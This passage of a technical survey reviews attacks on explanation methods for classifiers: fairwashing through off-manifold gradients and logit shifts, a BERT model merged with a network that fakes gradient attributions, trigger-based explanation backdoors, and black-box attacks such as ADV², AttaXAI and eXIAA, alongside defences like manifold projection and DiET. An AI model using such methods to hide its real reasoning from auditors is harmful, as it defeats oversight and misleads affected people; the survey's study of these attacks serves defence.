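| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 29 |

As with saturation, a zero slope doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores the feature. Suppose the model's score contains the term $3t^2-2t^3$, where $t$ is gender, coded as 0 or 1. The term is 0 at $t=0$ and 1 at $t=1$, so switching gender changes the score by 1. Its derivative, $6t-6t^2$, is zero at both values, and therefore for every person in the data. The term rises only between 0 and 1, where there are no data points.

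It is less clear that the retrained models worked this way. In the example, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 would give a person with $t=1$ a score of 1, and LIME and SHAP, which make larger changes to a feature, should detect the difference too. In the experiment, however, the scores also fell under these methods, as one would expect if the models had partly stopped using gender. Dimanov and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the models had not stopped. The retrained models were more accurate than models trained with the sensitive feature held constant, and plots of the average output against the feature showed that it could still matter.

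The retraining also changed the models more than one would infer from accuracy alone. Test accuracy fell by about 2 to 6 percentage points, but the retrained model disagreed with the original on 7 to 8 per cent of people in the Bank data, about 10 per cent in Adult and 16 to 19 per cent in German and COMPAS. An attacker who needed to keep individual decisions unchanged would have failed. Heo and colleagues give firmer evidence that an explanation can become false while the model's reasoning stays the same.

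Some retrained models treated the groups less equally than before, and others more equally. Dimanov and colleagues also construct a model that does not depend on the sensitive feature but refuses every deserving member of one group because of another feature. The sensitive feature correctly gets a score of zero in that model, but an auditor who took the score as proof of fairness would be wrong.

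### Slopes that the data leave open

Retraining can change the gradient so freely because training data say little about it. Suppose every example in a dataset has $x_2=0$, like a pixel that is always black. Then the functions

$$f(x)=x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde f(x)=x_1+10x_2$$

give the same output on every example, so no accuracy test on this data can tell them apart. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 10). The first gives $x_2$ no importance, and the second makes it ten times as important as $x_1$.

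Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that the data manifold is a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside an input space of $D$ dimensions. A model's values on the surface fix its slopes along the surface, but not its slopes in the remaining $D-d$ directions. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is then a second classifier that agrees with the first everywhere on the manifold and whose gradient matches the target in all the free directions. With scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between its gradient and the target is at most

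$$\frac{d}{D}$$

Anders and colleagues estimated $d$ at 30 for the MNIST-style images, which have 784 pixels. The bound is then about 0.04, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. They prove the theorem for the gradient, gradient times input and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Their example is a bank that decides on loans from gender (coded 1 or −1) and income (scaled from 0 to 1), with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds taxes paid as a third feature. Everyone pays 40 per cent of their income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

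| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated gradient | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

Gender now accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. But switching an applicant's gender still changes the score by 1.8, while going from the lowest to the highest income, with taxes rising accordingly, changes it by only 0.1.

The manipulated gradient correctly describes how the score would respond to changes that never occur among the applicants. If income rose by 0.01 and taxes stayed the same, the score would jump by 4. But the gradient misleads anyone who wants to know what separates the applicants who got a loan from those who did not. An auditor could also look for such jumps. If an applicant's recorded taxes were off by a thousandth of the top income, the score would move by 1, more than half the effect of gender. With real tax records, a manipulation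 this crude would soon produce odd decisions.

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues approximated the second classifier by retraining. One term in the loss kept the outputs close to the originals, and another encouraged the explanations to resemble a picture of the number 42. The manipulated maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to that picture.

| Dataset | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after manipulation (%) |
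|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97 | 98.84 to 98.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.72 | 94.48 to 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47 | 91.53 to 92.08 |

In their illustrations, the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients explanations of a single retrained model all showed the 42. This result is stronger than Heo's in one respect, because the class probabilities also hardly changed.

The same freedom helps attackers fool methods that are not gradient-based. Slack and colleagues (2020) hid a discriminatory feature from LIME and SHAP, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reuses their attack to test whether measures of explanation quality detect it. A person who sees only the decision about them and its explanation has little chance of detecting the manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek cite experiments in which detecting a manipulated explanation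 would have taken an impractically large number of user queries.

### Slopes that the softmax cancels

The model's owner can also change the gradients in a way that does not depend on where the data lie. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The probabilities stay the same for every possible input because they depend only on the differences between logits. But the gradient of the logit becomes $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$, and because $g$ is arbitrary, so is the gradient map. This matters because many explanation methods work on logits.

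The gradient of the log-probability escapes this manipulation. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and $\sum_k P_k\nabla g$ to the sum. The probabilities add up to 1, so both additions equal $\nabla g$ and they cancel. Adding $g$ also doesn't change the gradient of the usual training loss, because that loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class. Nor does it change the gradient of the difference between two logits, which can be used to explain why the model preferred one class to another.

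*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from logits tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the predicted class, while heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change. The effect can also occur without an attacker, because two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out.

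When the model is nearly certain of a class, the gradient of that class's log-probability is close to zero in every direction, which is a form of the saturation problem. The features keep their ranking in principle, but a reader who looks at the size of the scores may think that no feature mattered.

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet ordinary networks produce gradient maps that look sensible. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of a trained classifier also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this hidden model. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100 to match the distribution of real images more closely, its gradient maps became more structured and explanatory, although its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent. A tidy map may therefore show what is typical of a class rather than what the network uses to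 tell classes apart. They also recommend running deletion tests on probabilities or accuracy instead of logits, because tests on logits would measure the same hidden model.

#### Language models with a misleading partner

Explanations of the loss can also be manipulated. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a BERT text classifier with a small network trained to give almost uniform predictions but to have large gradients at irrelevant words, such as the first word of a sentence. The merged model agreed with the original on 99 per cent of sentiment predictions and 98 per cent of predictions about whether one sentence follows from another.

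They computed attributions from the loss, where a function added equally to every logit would have cancelled out. But the second network's predictions were only nearly uniform, and tiny differences between logits can have steep slopes, like the small sine wave in the earlier example. The table gives the percentage of sentences in the sentiment task in which the first word received the highest score.

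| Method | Original model | Merged model | Merged model, original part flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues first retrained the original classifier to have small gradients, so that the second network's gradients would dominate even more.

SmoothGrad failed here, although Heo and colleagues had found it hard to manipulate, so averaging over neighbouring inputs is not a dependable defence. Integrated Gradients resisted the attack well until the extra retraining, because it depends on how the output changes along the path from the baseline, where the merged model gave nearly the same outputs as the original. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Anders and colleagues targeted Integrated Gradients specifically and succeeded, presumably because most of the path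 from a baseline to a picture runs through unrealistic images, where the data do not constrain the model.

In a case study, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data with few female surgeons or male physicians. The classifier learned a strong gender bias. After the merger, the first word ranked highest in 97 per cent of gradient explanations, up from 6 per cent, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

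### Projecting the gradient onto the data

If the manipulation is in directions along which the data never vary, an auditor can remove those directions from the explanation. Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the tangent space, the flat surface that best fits the data manifold around the input. For the data with $x_2=0$, this sets the second score to zero, and both gradients become (1, 0). In the bank example, the original and manipulated models both get about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender ranks first again.

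The manifold of real images is unknown, so Anders and colleagues had to estimate it. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a 30-dimensional plane through each picture and its nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 pictures have no neighbours close enough for that, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and reconstruct it. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same step for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

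In tests by Anders and colleagues, projection made the maps of the original and manipulated models look alike again, and the projected maps were less noisy than unprojected ones. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) likewise finds structure in the part of an attribution that lies in the tangent space and none in the part at right angles to it. Anders and colleagues also retrained models to manipulate the projected maps directly. On Fashion-MNIST, these maps changed much less than unprojected ones, even when the researchers more than doubled the weight on the explanation.

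This test has a gap, because Anders and colleagues explained logits and their retraining kept the logits close to their original values. An attacker who only has to preserve the probabilities can add the same function to every logit, and if that function varies along the manifold, the projection will not remove its gradient. A two-class model illustrates both manipulations and both repairs. Its logits are $2x_1$ and 0, all the data have $x_2=0$, and at the input (1, 0) the first class has a probability of 0.88.

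| Change to the logits | Gradient of the first logit | Projected | Gradient of the log-probability | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |
| Add $10x_2$ to the first | (2, 10) | (2, 0) | (0.24, 1.19) | (0.24, 0) |
| Subtract $4x_1$ from both | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

None of these changes affects a prediction on the data. In the last row, the logit gradient has the wrong sign, so a feature that supports the class appears to count against it. Only the projected log-probability gradient is the same in every row.

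That combination gives the same explanation for two models that agree exactly on the manifold, but a retrained model agrees only approximately with the original, and a small, steep ripple along the manifold could still change the projected gradient. The projection also discards information a security analyst may need. With $\tilde f(x)=x_1+10x_2$, an attacker who can set $x_2$ to 0.1 raises the output by 1, yet the projected explanation gives $x_2$ a score of zero. The projected gradient is the better guide to what the model uses on ordinary data, but the full gradient is more useful for seeing how someone could attack it.

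Another remedy is to require that the model's full gradient lie along the manifold. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) shows that this is equivalent to requiring that the model be robust to changes that leave the manifold. If the data vary only in $x_1$, the function $x_1$ is unaffected by such changes, but $x_1+10x_2$ is not. An auditor could therefore test a model on slightly unrealistic inputs and treat a large change in output as a warning, though ordinary networks often show large changes too. The test would miss the same function added to every logit, because this doesn't change the probabilities.

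### Retraining the model to be explainable

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses retraining as a defence. Its method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), searches for the smallest part of each picture that preserves the model's output when a plain colour covers the rest. It alternates this search with retraining, which makes the model robust to the covering while keeping its predictions close to the original ones. The explanation is the part of the picture left uncovered.

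They tested DiET, with no attacker involved, on two datasets where they knew what a correct explanation should mark. In one, they added a faint patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled normal. The classifier relied on the patch alone, and its accuracy dropped from 100 per cent to 0 when they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, so a correct explanation should mark the patch. The other dataset contains digits on coloured backgrounds, with smaller digits as distractions. The table gives the overlap between the marked area and the correct one, divided by their combined area.

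| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.12 | 0.02 |

FullGrad combines gradients from all the layers of a network. The low scores of the last three methods on the X-rays show that explanations can be incorrect even when the model hasn't been manipulated.

Bhalla and colleagues then manipulated the models as Heo and colleagues had, so that the gradient always highlighted the top left corner. In deletion tests, the gradient-based methods did much worse, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which the manipulation had not targeted. DiET's results stayed about the same. This makes sense, because DiET measures the effect of removing large parts of the picture rather than the gradient.

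DiET explains the retrained model, not the one the company uses. The two agreed on at least 99.5 per cent of predictions, but a manipulated model also agrees with the original on data. DiET's theorem also assumes that the useful information in a picture is not redundant. When features are redundant, such as income and taxes in the bank example, several parts of the input could preserve the output equally well. The auditor also needs the model and the full training set, which a company that is hiding something is unlikely to provide.

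### Explanations that change only on a trigger

A manipulated model can give false explanations for only some inputs. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) describes explanation-aware backdoors, which he and his colleagues introduced in 2023. A trigger pattern in the input can change the explanation as well as the prediction, and both stay normal without the trigger. Correct explanations on clean test data therefore do not show that the model will explain inputs from other people correctly.

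Later work suggests that at least some of these backdoors are easy to disrupt. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, traced much of the effect to batch normalisation, a component that rescales the signals between layers using learned parameters. In tests on small images of objects and traffic signs, ignoring those parameters at prediction time and rescaling the signals afresh cut the attacks' success rate by about 99 per cent and the error in the explanations by about 91 per cent. Building the network without batch normalisation did not help, because the attack was then encoded in other weights. Softplus smoothing, which had worked against altered inputs, gave only limited protection. For two methods related to Grad-CAM, the median rank correlation with the original maps stayed below 0.3.

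Planting such a backdoor is much harder for an outsider who can only tamper with the training data than for the owner. Noppel describes a master's thesis on doing this through the data alone. The attack worked in some settings, but the attacker had to alter every training batch, and changing the batch order or the graphics card was enough to make the attack fail.

Well-meaning developers can end up in a similar position to Heo's lazy developer. Some penalize a model during training when its explanation highlights the background instead of the object, hoping the model will stop relying on the background. Noppel notes that this closely resembles a manipulation, since both add a penalty on the explanation to the training loss. The model may have learned to use the object, or it may only have learned to produce a map that highlights it. Replacing the background and checking whether the prediction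 changes can distinguish these cases, which the map alone cannot.

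## The 2020 black-box attack on security classifiers and its successors

Most of the attackers described so far had the model's weights and used them to compute gradients or to change the model. Someone who sends a file to a commercial malware detector usually sees only the verdict and perhaps the reasons for it. Kuppa and Le-Khac presented an attack for someone with only this access at a neural network conference in Glasgow in July 2020.

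### Deceiving the explainer alone or together with the classifier

Kuppa and Le-Khac drew up a taxonomy of explanation methods covering the security properties and threat models (what an attacker wants, knows and can do) relevant to cyber security. They then attacked gradient-based methods on three security datasets and models. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* describes the data as tabular, meaning each input was a row of properties instead of a picture.

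The attack had two possible goals, which Zhang, Al Hamadi and colleagues (2022) describe as the I attack and the CI attack in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security*. The I attack misleads the explainer but leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, while the CI attack misleads both the explainer and the classifier. In the earlier malware example, an I attack leaves the alarm in place but fills the list of reasons with an installer library and a font. A CI attack gets the file past the detector and also manipulates the reasons.

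In a CI attack, "misleading" the explainer could mean either keeping the original explanation or replacing it, and it is unclear from the summaries which one Kuppa and Le-Khac meant. For a picture, an attacker would often want to keep the original map, because a reviewer expects the highlight to stay on the object. For malware, the attacker would do better to imitate the explanation of a harmless file, because a reviewer who sees the verdict "harmless" with the reason "encrypts documents" has cause to check the file again.

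Kuppa and Le-Khac's success rates, counted against fixed thresholds, are easier to interpret than the average distances that DFKI records for some other researchers, but they depend on the threshold. Suppose five attacks leave top-10 overlaps of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with the original explanation. The success rate is 60 per cent if success means an overlap below 0.5, but 20 per cent if it means an overlap below 0.2. The average overlap is 0.46 regardless of the threshold, but it doesn't show that the last attack barely changed the explanation.

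A CI attack also has to meet both conditions on the same input, so measuring its success rate requires counting the inputs that fool both the classifier and the explainer. If 90 per cent of the altered inputs fool the classifier and 70 per cent fool the explainer, the share that fools both could be anywhere from 60 to 70 per cent.

The success rate of an I attack is evidence about consistency, since each success is a small change to the input that alters the explanation but not the class. The rate is a lower limit on how often such changes exist, because a failed search doesn't prove that there are none. The success rate of a CI attack is mainly evidence about correctness, but it shows only how often the explanation met the attacker's goal, and someone still has to check whether the explanation misdescribes the model. Neither rate tests confidence in the sense used here, because standard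 gradient-based methods attach no certainty to their scores. Kuppa and Le-Khac may have used "confidence" to mean the probability of the predicted class.

It is hard to judge how well the attack worked. Kuppa and Le-Khac call the results promising in their abstract, but neither the abstract nor the later summaries give success rates, query counts or dataset names. Their 2021 paper turned to privacy and to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction. In *Adversarial AI models for Cyber Security*, Kuppa included attacks through explanations in a larger framework, Cloud Atlas, as one way to keep testing a system's security.

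### Steering the class and the map separately

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) had already described a white-box attack that deceives the classifier and explainer together. The work started from the hope that explanations would help people catch adversarial examples, because an ordinary adversarial example often has a saliency map that looks quite different from the original image's. The attack, ADV², searches for a slightly altered image that the network assigns to a class the attacker chooses and whose map matches one the attacker chooses. In most of the experiments, the chosen map was the original image's, which makes this an explanation-preserving attack.

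They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, two networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169) and four explanation methods:

- the plain gradient;
- CAM, a predecessor of Grad-CAM that weights the last feature maps by the weights of the final layer;
- MASK, which searches for the parts of a picture whose replacement with noise lowers the class probability most;
- RTS, a separate network that has learned to produce a similar mask in one pass.

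The networks classified every image as the attacker's class when the explanation method was the gradient, CAM or RTS. With MASK, the rate was 98 per cent on ResNet-50 and 96 per cent on DenseNet-169. The average probability of the false class was at least 0.98 in every case. An ordinary attack, which ignores the explanation map, succeeded every time, so steering the map as well barely reduced the success rate.

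Zhang and colleagues compared the maps by measuring the average difference per pixel and the overlap (shared highlighted area divided by combined area). They also tried a detector that smooths the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes. The table gives their results on ResNet-50 for the two methods with the most detailed figures.

| Method | Attack | Distance from original map | Overlap with original map | Caught by smoothing check (%) |
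|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 97.3 |
| MASK | ADV² | 0.09 | 0.65 | 98.6 |
| MASK | ADV², adapted to the check | 0.09 | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| RTS | Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.29 | 97.3 |
| RTS | ADV² | 0.01 | 0.93 | 99.0 |
| RTS | ADV², adapted to the check | 0.02 | 0.94 | 3.4 |

The smoothing check caught nearly all the attacks until the attacker took it into account. Other versions of the check did somewhat better against the adapted attack, detecting up to 52 per cent. Tests using only attackers who don't know about a defence are therefore weak evidence that it works.

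Zhang and colleagues call a map plausible if its overlap with the original exceeds 0.5, a rule they borrow from object detection. The average overlap exceeded 0.5 for all four methods, but many individual maps could still fail the rule. An average of 0.65, for example, could come from overlaps of 0.9 on half the images and 0.4 on the other half. The success rates of 96 to 100 per cent cover only the false predictions, so the rate of attacks that produce both a false prediction and a plausible map could be much lower.

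The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, where the average overlap was above 0.62 for every explanation method.

#### A gap between prediction and explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of ADV² to a "prediction-interpretation gap". An explanation describes only part of what a classifier does, so the prediction and the explanation are partly independent, and an attacker can change one without changing the other. To test this, they chose a target class and a target map at random and searched for an image that would produce both. They conclude that an attacker can set the prediction and the explanation at will.

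The random maps are better evidence for the gap than the preserved ones. Take a linear classifier that chooses class A when $2x_1+x_2-1$ is positive and class B when it is negative:

| Input | Value | Class | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.1 | A | (2, 1) |
| (0.3, 0.3) | −0.1 | B | (2, 1) |

A change of 0.1 flips the class but leaves the map exactly the same. The map is correct both times because the first feature has twice the influence of the second, so an unchanged map doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. But a reviewer who waits for the map to look odd would miss the attack. An attacker could never produce a random map from this classifier because its gradient is the same everywhere. So making a network less curved, which helps against I attacks, does nothing to stop an attacker who wants to keep the map the same.

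Comparing several kinds of explanation may help, because Zhang and colleagues found that an image built to deceive one explanation method often failed to deceive a different type. A white-box attacker could presumably still target several methods at once with a harder search.

Zhang and colleagues left the black-box version to later work, but argued that an attacker could train a substitute for the classifier and derive the explainer from it. *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) pursues the same goal for an attacker who sees only the classifier's final decision, not its probabilities. It reports high success rates and high overlap with the original maps.

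### Reproducing a map through repeated queries

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* presents AttaXAI, a black-box attack with the same objective as the white-box attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which is to give one image the explanation map of another. The attacker submits an image and gets back its explanation map and the outputs for all classes. AttaXAI samples random variations of the image, compares how well they meet the objective, and changes the image in the direction that seems to bring it closer to that objective.

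Each attack could use up to 50,000 queries. The crudest way to measure a gradient, changing one value at a time, would take about three times as many for a single gradient, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A company that watches its traffic might still notice 50,000 nearly identical pictures from one customer.

The experiments covered five explanation methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. For each combination of method and model, the researchers used 100 random pairs of pictures. Every altered picture kept its predicted class. The table shows mean squared errors after 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

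| Model and dataset | Change to the picture | Distance from target map | Change to the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.010 → 0.034 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ → 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ → 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.010 → 0.034 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ → 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ → 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.010 → 0.033 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ → 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ → 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.010 → 0.033 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ → 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ → 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

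(For the last picture change, the paper prints 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the value at 40,000 queries is 0.027.)

The last 40,000 queries reduced the distance from the target map by only 25 to 34 per cent, while the change to the picture more than tripled. This happened because the objective rewards a similar map and steady outputs but has no term for staying close to the original picture, even though the researchers name that as a third aim. Many runs had stopped improving the map after about 25,000 queries. An attacker who stopped early would lose a little precision in the map but change the picture much less.

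The scale of the pixel values determines how visible the final change is. A mean squared change of 0.034 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.18. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 47 of 255 brightness levels, which would be easy to see. On the standardised scale that ImageNet networks usually take as input, it is about 10 levels, slightly above the 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed in several experiments. The researchers describe the changes as barely noticeable, which fits the standardised scale better.

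The distances from the target map look tiny because the scores themselves are tiny. If the scores in each map add up to 1, as in the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, the average score in a 224 by 224 pixel map is 0.00002, and the final error on VGG16 corresponds to a typical error per pixel of 1.4 times that average. Under the same assumption, the typical error per pixel for CIFAR-100 pictures, which have only 1,024 pixels, is about 0.9 times the average score. The thousandfold difference between the datasets in the table would therefore come mostly from the number of pixels.

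Even with errors of this size, a map can resemble its target if a few bright pixels dominate both, and the published examples do look alike. The researchers noticed that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing, and they called for a better measure.

#### Why Guided Backpropagation resisted

The plain gradient was the easiest method to steer in every experiment. Guided Backpropagation was the hardest on VGG16 and MobileNet, and on VGG16 with ImageNet its error was about ten times that of the other methods. On Inception-v3, however, it was one of the two easiest. The paper nevertheless concludes that Guided Backpropagation is the most robust of the five methods and the least risky as an explanation.

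That advice is hard to accept, because Guided Backpropagation behaved much like an edge detector in the weight-randomisation test. An attacker who must keep the picture looking the same must also keep most of its edges, so the method may resist the attack for the same reason that it explains an ordinary photo classifier poorly. Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated its explanations with white-box access, so AttaXAI's difficulty may reflect the limits of a search without gradients.

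### One step with the help of a second picture

*eXIAA*, an attack from November 2025, does not use a search. It finds the second most likely class for the original picture, takes another picture that the network assigns to that class with high probability, and faintly blends the most important features of that second picture into the original. The attack aims to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the class probability and the picture's appearance nearly the same.

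The attacker needs predictions, a set of other pictures and an explanation of the second picture. The attacker needs an explanation of the original only to check whether the attack worked. On CIFAR-10, pictures from the second most likely class always worked at least as well as those from the other classes.

The main experiments used pictures from 500 ImageNet classes, two networks (ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B16) and three explanation methods: saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs. The attack had two settings, the strength of the blend (3 to 15 per cent) and the share of the second picture's positive features (1 to 80 per cent). Random noise at the same settings was the baseline.

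The researchers measured the change in an explanation by adding up the absolute differences between the two maps and dividing by the total of the original map. If both maps have only positive scores and the same total, a change of 60 per cent means 30 per cent of the total has moved to other pixels. But the measure mixes changes in pattern with changes in size, so doubling every score counts as a change of 100 per cent, though the map would look the same after rescaling.

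The table gives the results for a blend of 3 per cent with the top 10 per cent of features. Each cell shows the change in the explanation, in per cent, then the average change in the class probability, in percentage points. The last column shows the results for stronger noise that changed the class probability about as much as the attack did.

| Network and method | Attack | Noise, same settings | Stronger noise |
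|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency map | 48.9 / 1.09 | 40.1 / 0.43 | 53.1 / 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6 / 1.06 | 35.4 / 0.43 | 50.4 / 1.04 |
| ViT-B16, saliency map | 49.8 / 0.75 | 23.6 / 0.19 | 52.4 / 0.75 |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9 / 1.08 | 31.5 / 0.18 | 85.6 / 1.08 |

At the same settings, the attack changed the explanation more than noise did, about twice as much on the transformer, but it also changed the class probability 2.5 to 6 times as much. When the two had an equal effect on the probability, noise changed the explanation more in all four rows. The attack changed it more in some other pairings. For example, on the transformer with DeepLIFT SHAP and 80 per cent of the features, the attack changed the explanation by 120.5 per cent, compared with 114.4 per cent for noise with the same effect on the probability.

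The stronger noise has three times the strength of the attack, so it may be easier to see, but at equal settings noise left the picture more similar to the original than the attack did, as the researchers expected. Settling this would require comparing the two at equal visibility. With DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18, noise beat the attack even at equal settings when only 1 or 5 per cent of the features were involved. These are among the settings an attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose.

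So the evidence that *eXIAA* is better than noise is fairly good for the transformer and weak for ResNet-18. People who rely on the explanations still have reason to worry, because noise alone changed the maps by half or more while moving the class probability by about one point.

An average change in probability also doesn't show how many images kept their class. A one-point shift won't change a confident prediction but can flip a close one, and the attack pushes towards the class most likely to replace the original. A count of unchanged predictions, like the one for AttaXAI, would have been more useful.

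### Access, cost and visibility compared

No experiment compares these attacks on the same images with the same measure, so the table can only list their conditions and results side by side.

| | ADV² | AttaXAI | *eXIAA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Weights of classifier and explainer | Outputs for all classes, explanation maps | Predictions, explanation maps, other pictures |
| Cost per picture | Up to 1,000 steps | Up to 50,000 queries | One step, after choosing a second picture |
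| Limit on the change | Fixed maximum per pixel | None in the objective | Strength and share of features |
| Goal for the explanation | The original map or any chosen map | The map of another picture | Any map far from the original |
| Effect on the prediction | False class in 96 to 100% of cases | Same class in every case | Probability mostly within 5 points on average |

*eXIAA* needs the fewest queries of these attacks but gives the attacker the least control. It can disturb an explanation, but the attacker can't choose what the new one will show. That would be enough to confuse a doctor but not to plant a particular false reason. AttaXAI lets the attacker target a chosen map, but it needs more queries.

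Fresz and colleagues suggested limiting the number of explanations per user to protect privacy. The same limit would hamper AttaXAI, which needs an explanation map for every query, but would hardly affect *eXIAA*, which can work with one. Withholding explanations altogether would block both attacks in their published form, but users would lose the explanations, and an attacker could still try a substitute model.

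It is unclear how far the image results apply to the kind of data Kuppa and Le-Khac used. A row of file properties usually has far fewer values than a picture, which should make a search easier, but an attacker can't change a property by 3 per cent if it is either present or absent. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, returned to security data with attacks on explanations for phishing, malware, intrusion and fraudulent websites. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies five attacks, three of them black-box, to four tabular datasets and measures how far the attributions drift in tree models. A tree model's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and neither the attacker nor the person who wants an explanation can use it.

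## Explanation tests on malware and intrusion detectors

A malware detector takes lists of permissions or sequences of instructions as input instead of pixels, so an explanation method that works for photographs may not suit a security analyst. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four neural networks from the security literature and compared explanation methods on them.

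| System | Task | Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Presence of permissions, system calls, network addresses and similar items | 98.0 |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 document properties, converted to yes or no | 99.4 |
| DAMD | Android malware | The app's raw instructions, up to 520,000 of them | 94.9 |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | 90.8 |

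The gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation need the network's parameters. The other three explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, only query the network with altered copies of the input. LEMNA was designed for security data and fits a mixture of linear models, whereas LIME fits a single linear model. The methods often disagreed, and on VulDeePecker each of the six gave a different list of top ten features.

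### Six criteria for an explanation method

Warnecke and colleagues judged the methods by six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy is the result of a deletion test.
- Sparsity is the share of scores close to zero, since an analyst can read only a short list. For one malicious app, relevance propagation gave 14 instructions a score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048.
- Completeness means that the method returns a usable explanation for every possible input. (It has nothing to do with scores that add up to a total.)
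- Stability is the overlap of the top features across three runs on the same input.
- Efficiency is the computing time per input.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot detach the explanation from the prediction.

The table gives averages over the four systems. Lower is better for accuracy, and higher is better for sparsity and stability.

| Method | Accuracy | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per input |
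|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

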